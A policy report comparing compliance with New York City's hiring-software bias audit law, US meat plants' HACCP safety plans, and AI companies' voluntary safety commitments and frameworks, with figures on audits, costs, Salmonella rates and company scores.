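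*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that chooses how open its product is to auditing and how much to spend on reducing harm. The vendor opens the product just enough to satisfy customers, because further evidence would only raise its expected penalties. Customers who would find it hard to switch also monitor the product less, since they could do little about what they found. In a worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when switching is very hard and no independent auditor has access. It falls to 27% when switching is easier, and to zero when strong independent audits are added.

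All three figures are based on the assumption that the vendor pays a penalty when evidence of harm emerges, but Local Law 144 has no such penalty. In the model, a vendor that faces no penalty spends nothing on reducing harm, and the chance of harm is 60% however good the audits are. Real vendors may also care about their reputation, which the model leaves out.

### What the published audits contain

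By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. Three-quarters of the reports used data from real hiring. Another 16% used test data, which the rules permit when real data are too scarce. Some of these audits used applicant scores from a random number generator.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these bounds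 rest on an extreme assumption. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The earliest audits looked very favourable, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined falling below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept those results private. Auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues thought that many tools on the market, if not most, fell short of the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

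However, employers do publish some bad figures. In the larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The difference from the earlier result is smaller than it seems, because a complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for the combinations.

The law gives employers a reason to hide bad results, because a posted audit can become evidence in a discrimination case. Suppose, hypothetically, that the city has a 1% chance of catching an employer that doesn't post its audit and would then fine it the full $547,500. The expected cost of not posting is $5,475. If posting a ratio of 0.7 raises the risk of losing a $2 million lawsuit by one percentage point, the expected cost of posting is $20,000. The employer saves money by not posting until the chance of detection reaches about 3.7%.

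Even an employer that complies fully may overlook discrimination. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women were 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. In shortlisting, however, the impact ratio between the sexes was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs. The paper argues that an audit under Local Law 144 would have cleared the system. An audit might catch these gaps if a tool did the shortlisting and the auditor analyzed jobs separately by pay and hours, but the rules let auditors combine different types of job.

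### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) summarises them for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Several of the 17 may involve the same company.

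All 32 companies had already published audits, and the agency took their names from lists by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison is good evidence that the agency checked published audits badly, but it does not cover employers that published nothing.

Limited resources, which the agency blamed for its reliance on complaints, are only part of the explanation, because the agency also left existing help unused. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. When the Comptroller tested the complaints system, three-quarters of the calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. Even a reliable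 hotline might receive few complaints, because applicants rarely know whether the law covers the software that assessed them.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency may act without a complaint, though it rarely does.

The agency has agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It will track complaints, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. As of 2026, the planned improvements therefore mostly concern employers that post audits or attract complaints, and null compliance remains.

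The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described Local Law 144 as in effect and cited the Comptroller's findings on weak enforcement. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would go further and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

### Why so few employers post audits

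Some employers probably could not comply, at least at first, because auditing hiring software was a new industry in 2023 and vendors did not always release the data. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. But the organisations behind the other 12 had already managed one audit, so most could probably have done another. They may have dropped the tool, decided that the law did not cover it, or become unwilling to publish. A few may have posted a new audit after the search ended, or where nobody found it.

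The clearest evidence of unwillingness to comply comes from clients who paid for an audit but declined to post it. They had the money, the auditor and the data, and the auditors thought the law covered the clients' tools. However, nobody knows how many such clients there were, and auditors have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

The survey answers fit the third explanation, that the law let employers decide that it didn't cover them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers also stayed outside the law by avoiding the tools altogether, even without enforcement. This would reduce any bias from software without increasing the number of audits. Whether it reduces discrimination depends on how fair the human reviewers are.

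In individual cases, the evidence can distinguish employers that refused to publish a bias audit from those that were unable to, and it rules out lack of money as the main reason the largest companies did not publish one. It cannot show how common each reason was, whether small employers were less able to comply, or which employers are truly exempt and which wrongly claim to be. The law's definition of covered software also hides both refusal and inability, because an employer that dislikes its audit results or cannot get its vendor's data can say that the software only assists its managers.

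Comparing customers of the same vendor would help. If the vendor gave all of them the same access to data, differences in whether they posted audits would have to come from the employers, and the city could ask those that posted none how they use the scores. Wright and colleagues propose a larger change, extending the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. If many of the employers that had posted no audits then began to post them, the old definition was probably a major reason they hadn't done so before.

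## Written safety plans in American meat plants

American meat plants have a harder task than New York's bias auditors, who apply a formula that the city wrote. Each plant has to work out for itself what could make its customers ill and write a plan to prevent it. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) introduced this requirement in July 1996. Until then, its inspectors had mainly looked at, felt and smelled carcasses, which can't detect *Salmonella*.

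The duty is a form of management-based regulation. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compare this form with two older ones, in which the regulator either prescribes equipment or steps, such as a cooking temperature, or limits results, such as the share of meat samples that contain bacteria. Management-based regulation instead lets each company plan its own method and usually requires it to carry out the plan. They argue that this works best when results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one instruction to suit them all. Meat plants fit both conditions. Perishable meat often has to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive, and the USDA oversees producers of everything from raw ground beef to meat-topped pizza.

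A regulator that issues a fixed instruction analyses the hazard once for everyone, whereas a planning duty makes each firm do its own analysis. This takes someone who understands both the firm's equipment and how food becomes contaminated. It also takes more willingness, because a firm that discovers a hazard its inspector would never notice gains little by writing it down, especially if the remedy is expensive. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm's expertise is most valuable for finding hidden hazards, which are also the easiest for the firm to conceal.

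### One plan, step by step

The USDA's system is called HACCP, for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Suppose a small plant cooks hams. Its owner draws a flow chart from delivery to packing and asks what could go wrong at each stage. The hazard is *Salmonella*, which raw pork may carry. Cooking kills it, so cooking is a critical control point, meaning a step where the plant can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The owner sets a limit of 70°C, which the centre of every ham must reach.

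To monitor this, a worker puts a thermometer into the thickest ham of each batch. One day it reads 64°C. The worker holds the batch back and cooks it longer, while the owner finds that the oven was overloaded and sets a maximum load. The worker records the temperatures and the correction in a log, which the inspector can read. Once a week the owner checks the thermometer in iced water and reviews the log.

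If the USDA had told the plant to cook ham to 70°C, the owner would have needed little more than a thermometer. To write a plan, the owner must also know that some bacteria survive cooking as spores and multiply if the ham cools slowly. An owner who does not know this will leave cooling out of the plan, and can then sell dangerous ham despite keeping a perfect log of oven temperatures.

Mistakes of this kind were common. In 2000–01 the USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth, slightly under 1% of those it inspected. Coglianese and Lazer report that 44 had significant violations, and that 42 of those 44 had an incomplete hazard analysis. They do not give the plants' sizes, so the figures do not show whether small plants did worse. But with so many failures, the problem was probably not limited to the smallest plants.

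The USDA lacked capacity too. It had inspectors in every plant, but they could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Plants did not need approval before they started, so a bad plan could stay in use for years.

### What the rule cost per pound

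The planning requirement took effect at larger plants first. Plants with 500 or more employees had to comply by January 1998 and those with 10 to 499 by January 1999. Very small plants, with fewer than ten employees or under $2.5 million in yearly sales, had until January 2000. From January 1997, the same rule also required every plant to have written cleaning procedures and slaughter plants to test for the bacterium *E. coli*.

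*Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (Ollinger, Moore and Chandran, 2004) reports a survey of 1,725 plants, of which 996 replied. The table gives the average cost of the whole rule, in cents per pound of meat, for the smallest and largest fifths of each type of plant.

| Type of plant | Yearly cost, smallest | Yearly cost, largest | Investment, smallest | Investment, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
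| Cattle slaughter | 2.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Hog slaughter | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Poultry slaughter | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Cooked meat, no slaughter | 1.8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Raw meat, no slaughter | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The smallest plants paid roughly two to six times as much per pound as the largest. Fixed costs explain much of this difference. The average cattle plant spent $6,800 on planning. A cattle plant in the smallest fifth produced about 186,000 pounds of meat a year, so a plan at that price would cost it 3.7 cents per pound of one year's output. For a plant in the largest fifth, which produced 260 million pounds, the plan would cost less than 0.003 cents per pound.

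Scale may not be the whole explanation. Hooker, Nayga and Siebert (2002) controlled for scale in *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit* and still found that very small plants paid more. Previous experience also seems to have helped. Among the smaller cooked-meat plants in the national survey, the 24 that already had a process control programme invested 2.0 cents a pound, and the 78 without one invested 5.8 cents. Yearly costs were the same in both groups. Plants that had set up such programmes voluntarily may have been better run in other ways, but the difference is what one would expect if plants that already had the skill had less to buy.

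The survey probably understates the burden on small plants. Its sample came from a database for 2000, so it missed plants that had already closed, and it left out plants where meat was only a side business.

According to the USDA's Economic Research Service (ERS), which commissioned the survey, written plans also suit small plants badly because these plants often make many products in short runs and may need a separate plan for each. The owner of a small plant also works on the production floor and sees directly what the manager of a large plant learns only from records. The plan therefore costs a small plant more and may add less. This argument is limited because an owner can see a dirty table but not the bacteria on it. Plant operators generally thought that the cleaning procedures did the most to reduce bacteria and that the HACCP plans were among the most expensive parts of the rule.

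The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the USDA that enforces the rule, had forecast that it would cost the whole industry less than $50 million a year. According to Ollinger and colleagues, plants spent about $380 million a year, plus $570 million in long-term investment. The forecast covered planning, records, testing and a little equipment, but left out the workers that plants had to hire and much of the equipment they had to buy to meet the standards. O'Keefe and Frazier, writing about AI regulation, distinguish substantive costs like these omitted ones from the cost of paperwork.

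Ollinger and Moore (2009) later analysed the survey in *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation* and concluded that the rule favoured large, specialised plants over small, diversified ones. They also found that, except in chicken slaughter, government-prescribed processing tasks cost 160–500% more than letting plants meet a standard by any method they chose. Letting plants choose their methods can therefore save money, at least for plants that know which method to choose.

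### Which plants closed

Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002), in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, followed 920 federally inspected plants that slaughtered at least one animal a week in 1996. By early 2000, 121 of the 609 very small plants had stopped slaughtering (19.9%), as had 42 of the 247 small ones (17.0%) and one of the 64 large ones (1.6%). Between 1993 and 1996, the rates had been 12.5% for very small plants, 16.4% for small ones and 3.4% for large ones.

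The later period was longer, which exaggerates the increase. If it is counted as four years and the earlier one as three, the yearly closure rate rose from about 4.2% to 5.0% among very small plants and fell from about 5.5% to 4.3% among small ones. More very small plants also opened in the later period, 79 compared with 50, probably because the economy was strong. Some plants counted as closed may only have moved from federal to state inspection.

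The timing also casts doubt on the view that written plans drove out the smallest plants. Very small plants did not need a plan until January 2000, and the count ended early that year, so nearly all of the closures counted among them came before the deadline. Some owners may have closed because they expected the requirement, and others because of the cleaning and testing rules already in force or for reasons unrelated to regulation.

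Muth and colleagues also estimated the effect of plant size on closure, controlling for factors such as age, local competition and wages. A very small plant was 35 percentage points more likely to close than a large one, and a small plant 55 points more likely, although those two estimates did not differ to a statistically significant degree. These figures are fragile because only one large plant closed. They also compare plants of different sizes in the same years, and small plants had been closing more often than large ones before the rule existed.

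A better test compares plants of the same size over time. Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation*, made this comparison for the years before, during and after the rule's introduction. Very small and small meat plants were more likely to close during the introduction than before it, but less likely afterwards. This may be because the rule hastened the closure of weak plants that would soon have closed anyway. For poultry plants of the same sizes, the rule had little effect on closures during its introduction but may have affected them later.

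In 27 interviews for the 2002 study, Muth and colleagues learned that many smaller plants had stayed open but dropped speciality, seasonal and ethnic products instead of writing separate plans for them. Large plants hired as many as 20 quality-control staff, while the smallest typically gave an existing employee, often the owner, about an hour a day of extra duties. The smallest plants also thought the rule required fewer changes. They may have been right, if their operations were simple, or they may have failed to recognise some of their hazards.

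### Salmonella before and after

The rule also set performance standards for *Salmonella*. FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2003* describes these standards as the maximum allowable prevalence for each product. FSIS tests samples to check whether plants meet them. The figures below are the percentages of samples that tested positive, taken from *Percent Positive Salmonella Tests in the PR/HACCP Verification Testing Program*. Broilers are chickens raised for meat.

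| Product | Baseline, all plants | Large, 2007 | Small, 2007 | Very small, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers | 20.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 15.3 |
| Market hogs | 8.7 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For these four products, plants of every size did better in 2007 than the average plant had done before the rule. Among other products, the exception was ground chicken from large plants, at 61.2% against a baseline of 44.6%, but the 61.2% comes from only 67 samples.

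Small plants had the worst results for chicken, but in ground beef the largest plants had three times the rate of the smallest. A large grinder may mix meat from many more animals, so one contaminated carcass would spoil a bigger batch. Whatever the reason, a plant's resources are a poor guide to the safety of its product unless one also knows what it makes.

The sharp fall in Salmonella at very small broiler plants in 2002 may owe more to which plants FSIS happened to test than to better safety plans. *USDA says Salmonella in meat and poultry is declining*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, put these plants' Salmonella rate up to 2001 at 34.7%, compared with 9.2% for large plants. According to The Pig Site's *USDA data show incidence of Salmonella reduced in raw meat and poultry* (2003), the rate at very small plants fell from 37.2% in 2001 to 8.4%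 in 2002. But there were few such plants, and by 2007 their rate had risen to 15.3%.

The Salmonella rate for all products combined has a similar problem. CIDRAP's *USDA finding Salmonella less often in meat* reports that it fell from 10.65% in 1998 to 3.8% in 2003. But only large plants were subject to the standards in 1998, and smaller ones joined over the next two years. CIDRAP's *USDA says Salmonella in meat and poultry declined in 2002* adds that the plants tested could change from year to year and that the USDA did not weight results by how much each plant produced. The programme was meant to check individual plants rather than measure contamination across the country.

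The staggered deadlines could have been a good natural experiment, with plants not yet covered as the comparison group, but FSIS phased in the *Salmonella* tests along with the plans. The baselines are for each product as a whole, so they cannot show how contaminated the meat from very small plants was before those plants had to have written plans.

Restaurant chains such as McDonald's had also begun to demand safer meat from their suppliers, and Ollinger and colleagues estimate that the industry made $360 million of long-term safety investments that the rule did not require. The rule introduced written plans, cleaning procedures and *Salmonella* limits together, so even if it caused the entire fall in contamination, that would not show that the plans were responsible. Contamination also continued to change long after every plant had a plan. According to FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella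 and Campylobacter Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry* (2021), the *Salmonella* rate in broilers rose from 11.5% in 2002 to 12.8% in 2003. It was 3.8% in 2014, even though FSIS was by then directing its tests at plants with weak or variable control.

The rule probably helped make meat cleaner, since so many products improved at once, but how much it reduced illness, the harm that matters most, is much less certain. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 23% fall in infections from seven foodborne bacteria between 1996 and 2001, but caution that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. According to CIDRAP's report on the 2002 results, human *Salmonella* infections stayed roughly flat from 1996 to 2002.

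### What small British food businesses took compliance to mean

The American studies measure costs and results but contain little about how owners understood their duty. Fairman and Yapp (2005) examined this among small food businesses in Britain, in *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses*. Owners tended to think they complied if they had done what the inspector asked at the last visit. They did not usually check their own practices against the law for gaps, which a hazard analysis requires.

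Fairman and Yapp concluded that self-written plans suited these businesses poorly and that direct instruction suited them better. When an inspector says "keep raw chicken on the bottom shelf", the owner can do it that afternoon. But owners who wait to be told what is wrong will miss any hazard that appears between visits, however precise the rules are, and the regulator needs enough inspectors to keep telling them.

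*Small business owner's capability to manage regulation and its relationship with compliance* (2011) draws on interviews with 111 owners and argues that a regulation's impact depends partly on the owner's ability to manage it. Two shops of the same size can therefore find the same rule easy or nearly impossible to follow. Classifying shops by number of employees would not show this difference.

### Model plans, training and extra time

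Regulators can supply some of the capacity that firms lack. Help for meat plants included non-binding guides to writing a plan and up to two years of extra time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates fish and most other foods, published detailed guidance for writing a plan it would probably accept. A processor could use other controls, but then had to show scientifically that they worked. Coglianese and Lazer note that firms may come to treat such guidance as binding and lose their flexibility.

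For a small firm, that could be a good trade. But as with the templates in the simple model of compliance, a cheaper plan may be unsound. An owner might copy a plan for cooked ham without noticing that the plant also slices it on a table used for raw meat. Training could help prevent such mistakes, and Coglianese and Lazer mention a proposal that industry groups help develop it. They also suggest that a regulator who reviews plans in advance can act like a free consultant. Canada's fish inspectors approved plans before use, while the FDA, which had fewer resources per site, checked them afterwards. Three years into the FDA's programme, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules.

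It is unknown whether this help narrowed the gap between large and small plants, because the cost survey and the closure studies do not compare plants that used a model plan or took a course with similar plants that did not. The help may explain the lower closure rate after the rule's introduction, but the weakest plants may also have already closed. Muth and colleagues recommended directing assistance to small plants, to the youngest plants, which might lack expertise, and to the oldest, which had ageing equipment. A regulator that followed this advice could have offered training to a randomly chosen half of these plants and compared the hazard analyses of the two groups.

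### How far the comparison reaches

AI developers also write their own safety frameworks. They first did so voluntarily, and some state laws now require it. These frameworks put the same burden of analysis on the company. But the companies that write them are more like the largest meat packers than a ham producer with eight employees, so the meat industry's cost gap has little bearing on them. The gap would matter more if lawmakers extended the requirement to small developers.

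The bigger difference is how well people understand the hazards. Microbiologists know which bacteria make people ill and what temperature kills them, so an expert can read a plan for cooked ham and see that the cooling step is missing. A laboratory can also test the ham. The test can miss contamination because it varies within a batch, but a positive result shows that a hazard got through, even if the plan looked sound.

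The hazards of a new AI model are less well understood than those in a meat plant, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the results of existing tests for them. A developer may leave a hazard out of its plan that outside experts would also have missed, and a good test result may mean only that the test was too weak to find the problem. Management-based regulation is attractive for AI because regulators can neither measure the risk well nor prescribe a remedy. Coglianese and Lazer warn that, wherever this method is used, those same conditions make it hard for a regulator to tell a good plan from a bad one.

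## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

In 2023 and 2024, leading AI companies promised governments that they would control the dangers of their models, when few laws required them to. No regulator could fine a company for breaking these promises, so *S* in the simple model of compliance was little more than damage to the company's reputation. The signatories ranged from Amazon and Apple to start-ups with very little revenue. Because they all promised much the same things, differences in what they did afterwards offer some evidence about their means and willingness to comply.

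### The promises made in Washington and Seoul

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Companies would have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming, and share their findings about risks with each other and with governments. They would guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, report each major new model's abilities and limitations, study AI's risks to society, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

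Seven companies signed the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it committed a company behind the frontier to little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's best existing model.

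In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced further promises at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 organisations, nearly all of them companies. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and signatories promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to explain publicly any later changes of approach and the reasons for them.

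Four more organisations joined later, and 12 of the 20 published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The other two were IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI on its own devices. Size does not explain who published. Samsung is one of the world's largest electronics companies, yet Magic, a small start-up that makes coding software, was among the 12. A small company could therefore write a framework, whatever its quality.

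### What a safety framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking to describe what a complete safety framework would contain. In such a framework, a company lists the ways its models could cause a catastrophe and works out how each might happen. It states how much risk it will accept and chooses measurable warning signs, pairing each with a required level of protection. It also describes the protections and names the people who decide whether to release a model and those who check their decisions.

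Suppose a company tests whether its model helps untrained people plan an attack with a pathogen. It decides in advance that if testers with the model complete twice as many planning steps as testers with only a search engine, its filters must block 99% of such requests and its security must withstand a well-funded thief. If it cannot show both, it stops work on the model until it can. The 99% is a threshold, like the 70°C in the ham producer's plan, but microbiologists cannot confirm that it is the right number.

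Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), and Cohere scored lowest (8%). The median was 18%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), and Microsoft and Amazon (18% each). SaferAI, the researchers' non-profit, had helped G42 write its framework. Expert help may therefore make up for a lack of experience, although SaferAI was also best placed to know what would score well on its own criteria.

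The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. On governance, which includes naming a risk officer and arranging audits, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Copying a rival's published commitment is easy, so most companies probably scored low on governance because they did not want to bind themselves. On analysing risk and setting limits, the hypothetical company would score only 28%. Companies may lack knowledge in that area that they could not buy from anyone.

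These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share such results.

### Company scores on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence of action on each indicator in documents that the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

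The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 (83%) and Apple met 4 (13%). The table groups the companies by approximate 2024 revenue. Revenue for listed companies comes from their accounts, and the bands for private companies are estimates.

| Revenue in 2024 | Scores (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Nvidia 50, Apple 13 | 58 |
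| $10–100 billion | IBM 53, Salesforce 50, Adobe 37 | 47 |
| Under $10 billion | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Inflection 37, Stability AI 37 | 52 |

Revenue alone is a very poor predictor of these scores, in large part because of Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. The group with the most revenue would average 67% without Apple, and the group with the least would average 41% without OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two could spend more than their revenue suggests because investors had given each of them billions of dollars, and both employed many safety researchers. If capacity means the money and skill available for this work, it fits their high scores and the low scores of the other five companies in their group. It does not fit Apple, which had more revenue than Google but met a sixth as many indicators.

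Apple signed only five months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, while every other signatory had at least 15 months. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September 2023 signatories 45%, but two months can hardly explain a gap of 24 points. The researchers suspect that the commitments already matched how the first group worked. This would be a selection effect, since the White House approached the leading developers first.

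The companies are also in different lines of business. Some signatories mostly do not develop their own models, so a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for them and may lower their scores for no good reason. The commitment on AI-generated sound and images, which covers four of the 30 indicators, raised some scores instead. Fourteen companies got full marks on it, many only because they made no models that generate sound or images and so had nothing to label. Apple did make such models and got none of the four indicators, so its score would have doubled to 27% if it had made only text models.

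The researchers counted only what companies published, although just one of the eight commitments required publication. A small company that tests its models carefully but has nobody to write about it scores the same as one that does no testing. The scores therefore partly measure companies' capacity or willingness to publish. Companies can also earn credit for modest efforts by publishing them. Meta met the indicator on protecting children because of its partnerships with child protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

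### The Frontier Model Forum and the security of model weights

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. All six scored above 60%, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical reports that help companies carry out voluntary commitments, so membership may add to capacity. Membership also earned some companies a point directly, because one indicator covered belonging to a body that shares information about risks. That point, out of 30, accounts for only about three percentage points of the 33-point gap.

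Inflection is the only company that signed in July 2023 without belonging to the forum. It scored 37%, similar to the later signatories, so early signing on its own did not bring a high score. This evidence is weak, however, because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which may have reduced the company's capacity to keep its commitments.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% if Palantir gets no credit and 23% if it gets full credit. Apple, Meta and Nvidia, which could all afford excellent security, were among the companies that scored zero. They may have had it without disclosing it, since publishing the details of a security system can help a thief. But each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, so some useful disclosure was possible.

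The study cannot show how much the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Every company met the indicator on reporting its models' capabilities, but any seller has reason to advertise those. Such a promise is shallow, like the treaties that Downs and colleagues criticised.

### Nine companies graded in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies that never signed the White House commitments, including three from China. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators in the evidence. On the grading scale, an A is worth 4.0.

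| Company | Score | Grade | Published a safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

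The top four are all well funded, but so are Alibaba and xAI. Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest companies and scored the same as Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese developer. xAI has far more money than Mistral, yet both failed. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and judged that its framework had little force because nobody had clear authority to act on it. xAI had scored 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The company did not become poorer in the following months, so a loss of capacity is unlikely to explain the fall. Part of the fall may reflect missing evidence, because xAI ignored the survey for the first time.

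The survey had 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Answering takes some staff time, but Z.ai did it, so Alibaba and xAI presumably could have too. Not answering also lowers a company's grade directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether the company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company therefore loses credit if it disagrees with the institute about the danger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

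Mistral told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by NDTV, that the index does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral publishes its model weights, which it told Axios lets business customers build in the safety controls they need. It also said that a few companies making safety decisions in private is itself a risk.

The objection is partly valid, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that customers run on their own computers. The three Chinese companies also publish models that anyone can download, and all three came in the bottom five. But Z.ai and Alibaba scored more than twice as much as Mistral. A company with open models can also publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised in Seoul, or a policy to protect whistleblowers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without getting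 an answer.

Chinese companies are hard to compare with the others for a different reason. According to the institute's full report, they work under binding laws, local regulations and technical standards, whereas American and European practice emphasizes voluntary plans and public documents more. The institute gave the experts a summary of the Chinese rules for each area to reduce bias in the grading, but the experts still applied the same standards to every company, regardless of size or country. They attributed the Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership, and advised all three Chinese companies to do more than follow the government's guidance.

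That advice makes sense if the laws miss the most severe risks. It also makes the index a poor guide to how well those laws work. A company that meets a strict legal duty without publishing anything may be safer than its grade indicates, and outsiders would struggle to find out.

### Changes to frameworks after publication

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, or how firmly it bound the company. He then checked whether someone reading the company's own account of the revision would have learned of the change.

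Zhu found 392 material changes in eight revisions that companies published with an account of what had changed. The companies did not clearly announce 252 of these changes (64%). For 134 of the 252, the company mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it, for example by writing only that its procedural commitments had changed. If these vague mentions count as announcements, the companies left 118 changes (30%) unannounced.

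Google DeepMind, for example, set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and illustrated it with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. The next version dropped that figure and compared the pace only with "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its thresholds as sharper.

Across all 12 revisions that Zhu traced, including four that xAI made without any account of the changes, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Counting the 173 new commitments as changes lowers that share to about 48%, so the frameworks often added some commitments while loosening others. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakened or removed commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

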